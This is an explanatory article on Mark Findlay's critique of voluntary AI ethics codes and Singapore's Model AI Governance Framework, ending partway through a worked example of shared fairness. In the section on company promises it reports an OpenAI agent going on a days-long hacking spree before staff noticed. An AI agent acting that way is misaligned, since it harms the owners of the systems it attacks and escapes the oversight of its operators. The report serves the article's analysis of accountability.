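# Mark Findlay's critique of AI ethics principles and corporate self-regulation

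## Findlay, voluntary AI ethics and Singapore's framework

Mark Findlay, a legal scholar, argues that voluntary ethics codes for artificial intelligence (AI) fail when nobody can make the organisations behind them answer for what they do. In his view, companies and governments write the codes with little help from the people who build AI systems or the communities those systems affect, and the balance of power does not change. Findlay and Seah write in *An Ecosystem Approach to Ethical AI and Data Use* (2020) that leaving major decisions about freedom, identity and civil liberties to voluntary codes without accountability should "never be considered satisfactory".

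Findlay and Josephine Seah, then a research associate at the same university centre, consider ethics an important standard for judging AI-assisted decisions, provided that people apply it in context. But they reject it as a replacement for binding rules.

### Findlay's posts and writings

Findlay came to AI from criminal law and criminology. According to ISLC's *Mark Findlay*, a profile on the site of a University of Milan research centre, Findlay spent more than twenty years at the University of Sydney, holding the chair in criminal justice and directing its Institute of Criminology, and has also held chairs in Hong Kong, Singapore, England and Ireland. Findlay was deputy director of Singapore Management University's Centre for AI and Data Governance in March 2020, when it held its first workshop on ethics with AI developers, and director by May. Singapore's National Research Foundation,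 a state body, funded the resulting paper, though Findlay and Seah say the opinions in it are their own. The publisher's note to *AI and Big Data* (2023), which Findlay wrote with Seah and Willow Wong, lists later posts at the British Institute of International and Comparative Law and at Edinburgh Law School.

Most of the work has co-authors. The main items, with dates from the centre's publication list, SMU Centre for AI & Data Governance's *Our Research*, and from publishers' records, are these:

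- May 2020: *An Ecosystem Approach to Ethical AI and Data Use*, with Seah. A shorter version followed in September in the proceedings of a Geneva conference on AI for Good.
- April 2021: *The Paths to Digital Self-Determination*, with Nydia Remolina.
- May and October 2021: two papers with Mabel Choo on data and platform workers.
- June and September 2021: *Trust and Regulation* and *Robots in Community*, both with Wong.
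- July 2021: a second paper with Seah in the centre's AI ethics series.
- June 2022: *Regulatory Insights on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a collection that Findlay edited with Jolyon Ford, Seah and Dilan Thampapillai.
- January 2023: *Depending on AI*, a paper by Findlay alone.
- 2023: *AI and Big Data*, and *Elgar companion to regulating AI and big data in emerging economies* (2023), with Li Min Ong and Wenxi Zhang.

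Findlay's latest known statement on the subject is a 2023 interview, so the critique is between three and six years old. Much of it predates the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and all of it predates Singapore's frameworks for generative AI and AI agents.

### What a list of AI principles contains

In an AI ethics principle list, an organisation names the values that AI systems ought to respect, such as fairness or privacy. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) mapped 84 such lists, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. More than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country had a document of its own in the collection.

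Jobin and colleagues sorted the contents into eleven principles. None appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, which means avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Findlay and Seah, citing the same survey, report six principles, apparently because they count justice and fairness separately.

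Issuers agreed more on the words than on what they meant. Under transparency, some wanted disclosure of source code, while others wanted disclosure of how a system uses data, what its limits are or who is responsible for it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while private companies mostly preferred technical solutions. The survey is also relevant to Findlay's complaint about practitioners, the people who design, build, manage and supply AI systems. Only three of the 84 documents specifically addressed developers or designers, although another 24 addressed people connected to the issuer, such as its employees. Developers may well have helped to write codes for other audiences, but judging by these figures, few issuers seem to have written specifically for developers.

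### Self-regulation, enforced self-regulation and binding law

A company regulates itself when it adopts a list of principles and polices its own compliance. No law obliges it to have the rules or to keep them. Under binding law, a legislature sets the duties and a public authority can act against a breach. One example is the European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024. As Chee explains in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (2026), the Act bans some kinds of AI and places duties on others according to risk. From late 2027, high-risk systems, which include tools that sort job applications, must keep activity logs and meet high standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. European and national authorities will enforce these requirements.

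Enforced self-regulation, which John Braithwaite proposed in 1982 as a strategy against corporate crime, lies between the two. A company writes rules to fit its own business, and a public agency approves and enforces them. Findlay and Seah cite Braithwaite where they reject voluntary codes, and one of the later proposals for repair, a licensing scheme, is also based on his model.

When a company breaks its own fairness rule under self-regulation, its managers decide what to do about it and may do nothing. They lose that choice under Braithwaite's model, because the agency can enforce the rule they wrote.

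### How the Model Framework is meant to work

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) released its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework, or Model Framework, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019 and revised it a year later. The second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), offers guidance to organisations of any size and in any sector that deploy AI at scale. Although a public agency wrote the Model Framework, it operates as self-regulation because each organisation decides whether to adopt it, which parts are relevant and how well its own practices match.

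Singapore's framework has two guiding principles. Organisations that use AI in decisions should make the process explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should be human-centric, with people's well-being and safety as primary considerations. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) acknowledges that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness are unattainable, but wants organisations to come as close as they can.

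PDPC wanted to turn familiar principles into business practice rather than write new ones. An annex to its framework collects twelve entries from other sources for reference. One includes impartial, externally visible redress for people harmed by an algorithmic decision, and organisations may adopt it if they wish. PDPC left legal liability and AI's wider effects on society out of the framework, and suggested that bodies such as the Centre for AI and Data Governance, which Findlay came to direct, could explore them.

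The practical advice covers four areas. An imaginary lender that uses AI to score loan applicants can serve to show what each involves.

The lender starts with internal governance. PDPC advises it to set out its ethical principles, build them into its existing risk management and make particular staff or departments responsible for each stage of the work, with support from the board. Employees who answer applicants' questions need enough training to know when to call an expert. PDPC illustrates each area with real companies. One example for internal governance is Mastercard, where a council of executives, data scientists and business staff reviews AI projects that an initial scoring marks as high risk. Low-risk projects go ahead without the council's review.

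PDPC distinguishes three levels of human involvement in decisions. A human may approve every decision ("in the loop"), supervise and take over when something goes wrong ("over the loop"), or have no power to override the system ("out of the loop"). To choose among them, the lender places its decision on a grid of the probability and severity of harm. In PDPC's example, an online shop's software can recommend food products without human oversight because a bad recommendation does little harm. Wrongly refusing a loan could harm an applicant much more, which suggests that a loan officer should confirm each refusal. But PDPC does not place lending on the grid. The lender decides what counts as harm, estimates its probability and severity, and weighs them against its commercial aims.

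Operations management concerns the data and the model. The lender should know where its records came from and whether they represent the people who now apply. If nearly all past borrowers had salaried jobs, the model may misjudge the self-employed. The lender can compare results across demographic groups. It can also run a counterfactual fairness test, changing a sensitive attribute such as race or gender in an applicant's record and checking whether the decision stays the same. PDPC also recommends that the lender record how it trained and selected its model, and retune the model regularly as customers change.

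PDPC's guidance sets no official threshold for fairness. Pymetrics, a recruitment software company that PDPC uses as another example, takes its threshold from American employment practice. If a model selects 50 of 100 male applicants, it must select at least 40 of 100 female applicants. PDPC also accepts that even the most essential technical measures may cost too much to apply to every algorithm, and encourages companies to focus on the features with the greatest impact.

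The applicant first appears in the fourth area, stakeholder communication. The lender can disclose that it uses AI, warn that a poor credit rating may lead other lenders to refuse as well, and explain that further evidence of creditworthiness could reverse the decision. PDPC suggests plain counterfactual explanations, such as telling the applicant that they would have got the loan if their average debt had been 15% lower. It also thinks it reasonable to offer human review when software alone has made a decision that materially affects someone. But these are only measures for the lender to "consider", and the Model Framework gives a rejected applicant no right to any of them.

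The 2020 edition came with two companion documents. The conference version of *An Ecosystem Approach to Ethical AI and Data Use* (2020) describes the first, the Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations, as a checklist. The lender assesses itself by using it to compare its practices with PDPC's recommendations. The second, the Compendium of Use Cases, shows how local and international organisations have compared their practices with the recommendations. PDPC envisages a forensic audit of an algorithm only at a regulator's request, and even then wants the expense weighed against the likely benefit. Existing law, including the Personal Data Protection Act 2012, still applies, and adopting the Model Framework is no substitute for complying with it.

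### From AI Verify to AI agents

The Model Framework recommended testing but supplied no tests. PDPC and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) supplied some in May 2022 with AI Verify, a voluntary toolkit for testing companies' AI systems against stated principles. *An Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes in Singapore and Worldwide (Part 1)* (2024), by Lai, Lim and colleagues, explains that AI Verify combines technical tests of a model with process checks on how the company manages it. The first version had process checks for all eight of its principles but technical tests for only three: fairness, explainability and robustness. The lender could therefore measure whether its model disadvantaged a group of applicants, but for human oversight it could only provide evidence of its procedures. The number of principles had risen to eleven by January 2025, according to *Governing AI*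 (2025), an official account in the Singapore civil service's journal, ETHOS.

In 2024, Singapore issued a separate framework for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The framework has nine dimensions, including accountability, data, incident reporting, security and content provenance. IMDA also launched Project Moonshot, a tool for testing large language models, and the AI Verify testing framework now covers generative AI, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's note *Launch of a new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

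The digital development minister, Josephine Teo, then launched a framework for AI agents at Davos in January 2026, which MDDI announced in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Agents are systems that plan and act over several steps, for example by updating a database or making a payment. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May, was updated in June, and incorporates comments from more than 60 companies. It too has four areas: limiting risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, technical controls, and responsible use by end users.

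If the lender let an agent pay out loans, IMDA would advise it to restrict the agent's access to other systems and require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Because people tend to trust capable machines too readily, IMDA also recommends that companies check whether this approval is effective by monitoring how often human reviewers override the agent and how long they take to respond.

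Singapore issued two more sets of guidance in July 2026. Singapore Business Review's *PDCP sets guardrails for personal data in GenAI development* (2026) reported PDPC's guidelines on personal data in generative AI. IMDA published voluntary guidelines for consumer chatbots. Telecompaper's *Singapore issues voluntary transparency guidelines for AI chatbots* says these centre on a standard "Chatbot Info Card", on which a company discloses what its chatbot can do, its limits, how it handles data and where users can complain.

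No general AI law backs these documents. Lai and colleagues called the regime entirely advisory in 2024, and the summary of Chee's September 2026 overview still describes Singapore as relying on voluntary frameworks and sector-specific rules. The binding requirements come from laws that apply whether or not a company uses AI. For the lender, the most immediate is the Personal Data Protection Act. PDPC's advisory guidelines of March 2024 explain how the Act applies to AI systems that make recommendations or decisions, including when a business may use personal data without consent to improve an existing product. Other examples in ETHOS include the government's power to issue correction notices against false news online and a Penal Code offence that covers threats to distribute intimate images. In finance, the Monetary Authority of Singapore has had principles on fairness, ethics, accountability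 and transparency since 2018, but these are also guidance.

Ministers now talk of going further. According to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026), Teo compared AI in September 2026 with civil aviation, where hundreds if not thousands of standards and regulations protect passengers. She said that AI would in time need "similar set-ups", but gave no date. On 4 November her colleague Jasmin Lau told Parliament that safeguards and standards for agents were still in development and that the government would assess whether the country might eventually need a national registry of agents. According to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), the Monetary Authority is working with banks and AI firms on a system that verifies an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through. GovTech, the government's technology agency, is building an internal registry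 of the agents that public bodies deploy and the officers responsible for them.

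## Why Findlay says voluntary principles fail

Findlay and Seah trace the rush of AI principles partly to a loss of trust. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy exploited the data of millions of Facebook users, companies that trade in personal data needed to repair their reputations, and ethics was one way to do it. Findlay and Seah make five criticisms of voluntary principles. Some come from other scholars, and some are better supported than others.

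### The argument

Findlay and Seah borrow the criticism that lists of principles are vague and that the values on them can conflict. They cite the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt on loose definitions and on how little engineers can do with abstract principles in their daily work, and Jess Whittlestone and colleagues on conflicts. For example, a lender that wants to check its model for racial bias needs to know applicants' race, but respect for privacy is a reason not to collect it. A list that names both fairness and privacy leaves the lender to choose. Findlay and Seah add that the most popular principles in the survey by Jobin and colleagues, such as transparency, are comparatively easy to apply and compatible with individual self-interest, while communal values such as solidarity and dignity rank at the bottom.

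Principles also tend not to reach below senior management. Findlay and Seah cite an Oxford University computer science page where principles are described as a smokescreen that never drifts below the boardroom or the ministry. They call this a cynical reaction, but they too argue that the codes managers adopt hardly affect the decisions of the engineers who build a system and the clients who use it. Some companies claim to have tested their principles on their own staff, but Findlay and Seah suspect that these exercises confirmed what managers had already decided and gave employees little chance to dispute it.

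Findlay and Seah take almost all of their criticism of corporate motives from other scholars. Karen Yeung, Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna argued in 2019 that nobody should expect companies in highly competitive markets to keep voluntary standards when doing so loses them business. Findlay and Seah cite them, along with Rodrigo Ochigame and Thilo Hagendorff, for the further claim that technology companies promote ethics as a substitute for legislation. Their example is the Partnership on AI, an alliance whose members included Amazon, Apple, Baidu, Facebook and Google. The alliance conducts research, but Hagendorff argues that companies also advertise their membership when they want to avoid legal regulation.

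A company may believe in its principles and still drop them when a rival gains an advantage, or it may adopt them to keep legislators away. A critic needs evidence of motive to prove the second charge. The first requires only that following the principles costs money and that competitors can ignore them, and it is enough to support the case for binding rules.

Findlay and Seah's most distinctive criticism is their comparison with corporate social responsibility, the voluntary social and environmental programmes that many large companies run. They warn that when ethics depends on corporate sponsorship, it can become an internal management language that makes antisocial conduct look normal. Unlike ethics washing, which misleads outsiders, this affects a company's own employees, who learn to describe a harmful product in approved terms. Findlay and Seah name no company where this happened, so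 it remains a hypothesis.

These weaknesses would matter less if somebody could enforce the principles, so Findlay and Seah, following Braithwaite, insist on rules that require compliance. They wrote in the first months of Covid-19, when governments were imposing strict legal limits on movement and association.

Findlay and Seah also use the pandemic as an example of what ethics can do. Doctors short of ventilators had to decide which patients to treat first, and their choices depended heavily on ethical judgement as well as on the available equipment. Findlay and Seah therefore still see a role for ethics alongside binding rules, provided that people admit the political, medical and commercial pressures on a decision.

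### The Model Framework

The charge of vagueness applies less to Singapore's framework than to most lists, because PDPC turned its two principles into practical measures. But PDPC left companies to resolve the conflicts. It notes that explaining how an algorithm detects fraud or money laundering could help criminals avoid detection, and that detailed explanations may expose confidential business information, so each organisation decides how much to disclose. An organisation may even deploy AI in a way that is inconsistent with its own values, if it does so consciously and documents its reasons.

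Findlay and Seah complain that the framework addresses organisations as a whole and relies on senior managers to carry it out, which leaves engineers, developers and end users with little they can apply. The official text only partly supports this criticism. PDPC calls the support of top management and the board crucial, but it also suggests that companies could bring ethics into day-to-day operational decisions, and that staff who work directly with models may need training to detect bias. It qualifies these suggestions with phrases such as "if necessary", and it treats employees as people to whom managers assign duties. PDPC proposes channels for customers to contest a decision, but none for engineers to object to a project.

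A public agency wrote the framework, so the charge that companies draft their own rules does not apply directly. But companies did give feedback on it. PDPC thanks 38 organisations for their feedback, including Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, but no trade union or consumer association. The framework's examples also come from companies. Less than two years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, PDPC presented Facebook as committed to transparency, citing a feature that tells users why a post appears in their News Feed.

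Another illustration is Grab, a Singapore-based ride-hailing company that assessed the risks of its own system for allocating trips. The system allocates more than 5,000 trips a minute without human oversight. Grab reasoned that no human could review so many decisions and that a poor allocation often does little or no harm to life. A driver might be more concerned about lost income, which is absent from PDPC's account of the assessment. Findlay and Seah discuss neither company, but the Grab case supports their criticism better than anything they report about the framework.

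Findlay and Seah's own evidence on adoption is thin. They write that their conversations suggest "reserved uptake", particularly among government bodies, and that this impedes the voluntary approach. The conversations took place between November 2019 and April 2020, so participants had at most a few months to respond to the second edition. Citing confidentiality, Findlay and Seah do not say how many people or organisations took part. They add in a footnote, without a source, that the framework's promoters seemed to have expected more engagement from senior managers. In January 2020 the government said that more than fifteen organisations had adopted the framework, including the banks DBS and HSBC, according to a press release that Marketing-Interactive reported. That figure does not settle the extent of uptake, since it covers organisations of all sizes internationally and does not measure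 how thoroughly each applied the guidance.

Findlay and Seah also mention a new "trust mark" and graduated penalties for non-compliance, which they dismiss as more top-down measures. They give no source, and the second edition of the Model Framework contains neither. They may have been thinking of IMDA's Data Protection Trustmark, but that certifies accountable handling of personal data, not AI ethics. The error weakens their own claim that nobody has to comply, because penalties would have put some compulsion on companies that adopted the framework.

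### AI Verify and the pandemic

Findlay returned to Singapore's approach in a 2023 interview with Hirdaramani for *What will ethical AI governance in the age of ChatGPT look like?*, an article on the public-sector news site GovInsider. By then companies could test their systems with AI Verify. Findlay called the toolkit a good starting point but thought it might still be too top-down. A company can use it to evaluate a finished system against ethical principles without finding out whether those principles ever reached the system's developers.

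Findlay's other objection was that irresponsible companies might evaluate only their good practices. A lender, for instance, could publish a favourable fairness result and never test how its model handles faulty data. AI Verify's design allows this. Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, describe it as a toolkit that companies run in their own computing environment and that sets no ethical standards. Findlay named no company that had been selective, so his objection is about what the toolkit permits. Requiring companies to report every test would address the objection, but would not show whether developers had absorbed the principles.

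In the same interview, Findlay used the pandemic to argue for "ethics plus", his term for ethical frameworks with stronger legal controls. Governments and companies shared data on a huge scale to slow the spread of Covid-19, and he said many of the protections people would expect from ethical practice "just disappeared". If a protection depends on an organisation's goodwill, the organisation can withdraw it when another goal becomes more urgent.

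As early as 2020, Findlay, Loke and colleagues worried that governments might turn emergency pandemic monitoring into permanent surveillance, with help from the companies that supplied the technology. They did not dispute the short-term need for it. *Ethics, AI, Mass Data and Pandemic Challenges* compared surveillance and contact-tracing measures around the world, with Singapore and China as its main cases. Findlay and his colleagues asked whether authorities had defined the purpose of tracking narrowly enough to limit other uses of the data, whether citizens knew of those limits, and whether any mechanism guaranteed that the data would eventually be deleted.

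The 2020 paper was partly a forecast, and its authors called the exercise selective and speculative. Findlay was looking back when he made his 2023 remark, but he gave no example in the interview of a protection that vanished. The argument also does not show that law would have held up better, because governments can suspend or amend laws in an emergency. Law does have one advantage over a voluntary code, which is that a government normally has to act openly to remove a legal safeguard, and a court or legislature may be able to challenge it. A company that stops following its own code may not have to tell anyone.

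### The case for voluntary guidance

Allen and colleagues, who work at Findlay's former university, defend Singapore's approach without claiming that companies will behave well unprompted. They place it between self-regulation and formal law and call it quasi-regulation, in which a government influences what businesses do without making binding rules. They think legislation covering AI in general is probably the hardest kind to get right, partly because legislators struggle to define AI precisely.

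Guidance is quicker to issue and correct than legislation. PDPC needed only a year to revise the Model Framework, adding advice on robustness and auditability after feedback from industry. The European Union's requirements for high-risk systems will not apply until late 2027. Hirdaramani reported in 2023 that the rapid growth of generative AI had delayed agreement on the draft European law.

Officials also argue that they need to learn before they legislate. In 2023 they told the press that they were studying how industry used AI so they could work out what regulation might be needed. Wan Sie Lee of IMDA told Hirdaramani that benchmarks for fairness or safety often depend on the particular use, and that the government hoped to develop them from companies' experience with AI Verify. Allen and colleagues add that voluntary guidance lets Singapore, a small country that imports most of its technology,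 avoid a direct clash with the differing rules of the United States, the European Union and China.

The most direct answer to Findlay is that companies in Singapore already face binding law. Someone who suffers injury, property damage or financial loss because of an AI system can sue in contract or tort (the law of civil wrongs). The Road Traffic Act and Health Products Act also cover some specific uses of AI. Yeong Zee Kin, chief executive of the Singapore Academy of Law, argued in *Singapore's twin engine approach to AI regulation* (2024) that the country had updated its laws to support AI and was ready to pass new ones. Allen and colleagues also stress that Singapore's government can legislate faster than most.

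Regulators do use their powers. Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure* lists penalties totalling S$1 million over the data breach at SingHealth, a public healthcare group. It also lists S$27.45 million in penalties that the Monetary Authority imposed on nine financial institutions in July 2025. Authorities issued their first implementation directive under the Online Criminal Harms Act in September 2025, ordering Meta to act on impersonation scams. By early 2026 they had issued three more, to Meta, Apple and Google.

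This record shows that technology companies in Singapore do not operate outside the law, but it answers only part of Findlay's complaint. Regulators acted because the companies had breached statutory duties or because a statute let regulators issue orders. No statute requires the lender to carry out PDPC's fairness tests or to explain a refusal in the way PDPC recommends. A rejected applicant would have to frame the complaint as a breach of data protection law or as another existing legal claim. The government's ability to legislate quickly also helps only after officials learn of a harm, and the Model Framework does not require companies to report harms.

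Singapore's civil service journal, ETHOS, judged in 2025 that the Model Framework had served the country well and remained relevant to older kinds of AI. Allen and colleagues defend the approach as flexible and good for innovation, but they question whether it can secure accountability in the long run and suggest stronger measures. Their view on accountability is close to Findlay's.

### Company promises in 2025 and 2026

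Later events allow a partial test of both positions, although Findlay has not used them as examples. The most systematic evidence comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Fifteen companies made eight promises to the US government in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, reporting publicly on the models' limits and protecting model weights, the learned numbers needed to copy a model.

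Wang and colleagues split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator they found sufficient evidence for. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

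A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, but it does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. Some promises were also a poor fit for some signatories, several of which largely do not develop models. Because the researchers had no comparison group, they could not tell whether the promises changed anyone's conduct or whether a law would have achieved more.

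The study supports Findlay more clearly on the design of voluntary promises than on companies' good faith. Wang and colleagues found the wording so vague that they had to devise their own criteria for compliance, and nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor it. Two years on, the public still could not tell what many of the companies had done. The researchers recommend improving voluntary commitments rather than abandoning them, with more precise promises fitted to each kind of company and evidence that outsiders can check. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. This is some evidence against the view that industry alliances serve only as a shield against regulation, although members may score higher because they are larger and put more effort into publishing. Findlay and Seah accepted in 2020 that a large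 multinational may give up market share for the sake of its reputation, while smaller firms on tight margins may be unable to do so.

Companies can also fail to notice what their own systems are doing. An opinion article in the Straits Times, *A 'human in the loop' isn't enough when AI starts acting* (2026), cites a July 2026 Reuters report that one of OpenAI's agents went on a hacking spree for days before OpenAI officials noticed. A company can sincerely hold standards and still not see that its own system is breaching them. Outside monitoring might catch this kind of failure, which Findlay and Seah discuss less than incentives and power.

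Some of the strongest recent support for binding rules has come from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that the transparency laws and similar measures his company had favoured were not enough. He wanted mandatory testing for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, he added in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom, which is close to the argument Findlay and Seah took from Yeung and colleagues.

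Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, limits on how far AI may speed up its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still sees a use for voluntary action. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to employees', and Amodei believes that such examples put pressure on rivals. For instance, job candidates who choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice can tell the companies they turned down. But Amodei concedes that this influence is strongest when Anthropic leads the field, and that leading also speeds up the field.

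Anthropic's call for legislation suggests that it is too simple to say corporate ethics exists to prevent it. The company may still be acting partly out of self-interest, and Axios expected critics to accuse it of seeking strict rules that would lock in its dominance. Amodei's proposals deal with the most advanced models and the catastrophes they might cause, while Findlay is at least as concerned with ordinary uses of data. So a law built on Amodei's five elements could leave the Singapore lender free to ignore the PDPC's advice.

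## What AI practitioners said, and the shared fairness method

Between November 2019 and April 2020, Findlay and Seah talked to people who build AI systems about whether ethical principles reach them. They ran pilot focus groups and workshops with young designers at a large multinational technology company, private consultants, and developers at state-sponsored AI organisations. Team leaders, trainers, client service staff and management representatives also took part. When Covid-19 restrictions began, the researchers moved the conversations online.

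They wanted to know how practitioners decide who should deal with an ethical problem, and how responsibility for it gets passed to someone else. They also hoped that talking about responsibility would lead participants to accept more of it, which made the pilot a first attempt at a remedy too.

### The conversations

Each conversation had three stages. Participants began by describing their work with AI and data, which gave them time to build some trust. They then compared their idea of ethics with the one their employers taught, and the researchers showed them a list of eleven principles, evidently the ranking from the survey by Jobin and colleagues. Participants said whether the terms made sense and whether they would reorder them.

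In the last stage they discussed hypothetical projects. When Wong interviewed Seah about this in January 2021, in *Researching AI and Data Governance*, Seah recalled asking participants who would be responsible if the same thing happened in their company, and whom they would talk to about it. The conversation ended with what language would make ethics useful to people doing technical work.

### The workshop of 2 March 2020

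The best-documented session is a workshop that Findlay and Seah (2020) described in *Conversations on Ethical AI* three days after it took place. Four practitioners attended. One was a software engineer at an online marketplace, and another automated routine work for organisations and had previously automated decisions at a large platform. The two more experienced participants came from marketing and banking, and the banker had consulted on the Monetary Authority's principles for AI in finance. The published notes do not show who said what.

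One participant complained that there was too much talk about ethics and that organisations had ethics codes the way they had mottos. When asked which principle mattered most, one participant said doing no harm and another said protecting your own reputation and the company's. Someone doubted that the principles below the top three on the list (transparency, justice and fairness, and non-maleficence) were much use, and added that the meaning of fairness depended on context.

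The researchers then presented five hypotheticals:

| Hypothetical | Some of the replies |
|---|---|
| Biased data leads to unfair law enforcement, and the client refuses to identify past bias | Clean the data or build on abstract data; ask what the client will do with a prediction |
| Facial recognition, with a risk that someone markets the data | Ask people to opt in, and tell them which third parties receive the data and why |
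| Health records, with data leaks and unfair allocation | Separate or protect private data, though a tight timeline may get in the way |
| A corporate data audit under market pressure | It is "unprofessional" to say that nobody can audit data because nobody can explain it |
| The meaning of ethics and the role of the end user | Makers bear some responsibility for abuse of what they make; designers might not |

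Most of the solutions were technical, such as correcting a dataset or removing attributes like gender. Yet none of the four practitioners mentioned IBM's AI Fairness tools or Google's What-If Tool, which help developers check a model for bias. Findlay and Seah wrote that it would be useful to know whether practitioners had heard of such toolkits, which suggests that the two did not ask them. With so few people, the lack of any mention is weak evidence that the tools had failed to reach developers.

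Some of the testimony goes against Findlay and Seah's argument that competition weakens voluntary standards. One participant thought that companies would probably not be ethical without competition, because "competition prompts ethics". Another said that companies know an ethical reputation attracts the best workers. According to one comment, start-ups tend to ignore ethics until they are too big to avoid questions about their reputation. Competition may therefore improve conduct once a company has a reputation to protect, at least where customers and job applicants can see what it does.

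Other remarks support the case for binding law. One participant said Google had responded to ethical challenges only under the influence of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Another recalled that after the GDPR, their company had a data governance council that included the data team, because the company was liable for the client data it handled. Findlay and Seah want developers to have forums like this council, which legal liability seems to have helped create.

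### Deadlines, contracts and a broken protocol

In other sessions, participants spoke more about pressure from clients. One said that on a project for another company, the contract terms drove most choices and left little room for ethics. The participant said the team broke no rules but rushed to meet deadlines, and people did what they had to do as long as nothing was flagrant.

The same participant once noticed colleagues violating a protocol for transferring data and raised concerns. Everyone, including the people who had drafted the rules, continued the violation because no other feasible way of transferring the data would have satisfied the contract. The participant said that no personal data had leaked. Clearer principles or better training would probably have made little difference, since the participant had recognised the problem and spoken up. This case is the best evidence for Findlay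 and Seah's conclusion that the wording of a company's principles matters less than whether employees have a route for acting on them.

Contracts can also discourage people from asking ethical questions. Seah told Wong that when the researchers asked how one company documented its work, its staff cited non-disclosure agreements and stopped talking. Seah concluded that companies stop asking whether their work is ethical when they believe a contract protects them.

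Across the pilot, Findlay and Seah found confusion about who was responsible for ethics and uncertainty about whether particular jobs raised ethical questions at all. One participant felt that simply building a model had no ethical effects. The language was another obstacle. Participants quickly replaced "non-maleficence" with "harm", and one wondered whether dignity was just part of privacy. The researchers also found interest in the subject and a wish for help in spotting problems.

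Findlay and Seah kept participant numbers confidential, so it is hard to judge how common these experiences were. The comments they published are reworded selections from early 2020, some of them from the March workshop. They did not try to recruit a representative sample, and they call any wider application speculative. *Researching the AI/Human Interface* (Findlay, Seah and Wee, August 2020) describes the work as a large-scale investigation but also gives no figures.

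### What larger studies found

Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Each received a summary of the Australian government's eight voluntary AI principles and discussed the three or four most relevant to their work. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, and privacy and security in 17. Fairness came up in only ten and human-centred values in three.

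This casts some doubt on Findlay and Seah's finding that practitioners see fairness as a central priority. They designed their hypotheticals around fairness, so participants were likely to talk about it. The two groups also did different work. Twelve of the 21 Australians led teams or groups. All 21 worked for a public research body, and some relied on an ethics committee to confirm the requirements for using sensitive data. The participant who objected to the data transfer mentioned no such committee. Sanderson and colleagues warn that people at one organisation may not represent AI developers in general.

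The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. It found that awareness had grown, work on responsible AI had become more professional and routine, and companies increasingly used toolkits and guidelines, so Findlay and Seah's observation about toolkits is probably out of date. Findlay and Seah's other findings have lasted better. The review found that practitioners still lacked training and support from their organisations, and that the available tools often did not suit their products and ways of working.

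Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, but their conclusions are unflattering to industry. They want regulators to demand real accountability rather than procedural compliance. A Singaporean study was worth doing because only nine of the 161 papers reviewed had participants from Asia, while 130 had participants from the United States.

More recent evidence from Singapore comes from a roundtable on companies outside the technology sector. In a March 2026 report, the National University of Singapore (NUS, 2026) found that governance frameworks often remained too abstract to guide these companies, which responded with shallow compliance or did nothing.

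Some large companies have dealt with the confusion over responsibility by setting up specialist teams. Interviewees in *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) described formal release processes in which ethics staff and senior leaders independently judge a product using documents submitted by the product team. Ethics teams also built reusable tools into shared software, so that they could reach many developers without sending a colleague to each project. These arrangements make it clearer who reviews a product, but they leave much of the judgement to specialists and managers, while Findlay and Seah wanted to spread that judgement more widely.

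### Shared fairness as a procedure

Under what Findlay and Seah call mutualised responsibility, everyone who takes part in a particular decision has a duty to make it fair. They hope the result will be shared fairness. They reject appointing one person, department or level of management as the judge or guarantor of fairness, but they do not want to make everyone responsible for everything.

Their account of the method implies a sequence, although they do not present it as a checklist. A team identifies a decision, asks who takes part in it, agrees what fairness requires there, shares the responsibility and creates a safe way to object. The following example uses the workshop's law enforcement hypothetical, with invented details, to show how this might work.

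Suppose a police force hires a software company to predict who is likely to commit burglary, and gives it ten years of arrest records. The company's team has to decide whether to train its model on these records. If officers patrolled some districts more heavily than others, the records will partly reflect where the police looked. The decision involves the engineer who prepares the data, the team leader who sets the schedule, the account manager who negotiated the contract, and the police who supply the records and will use the predictions.

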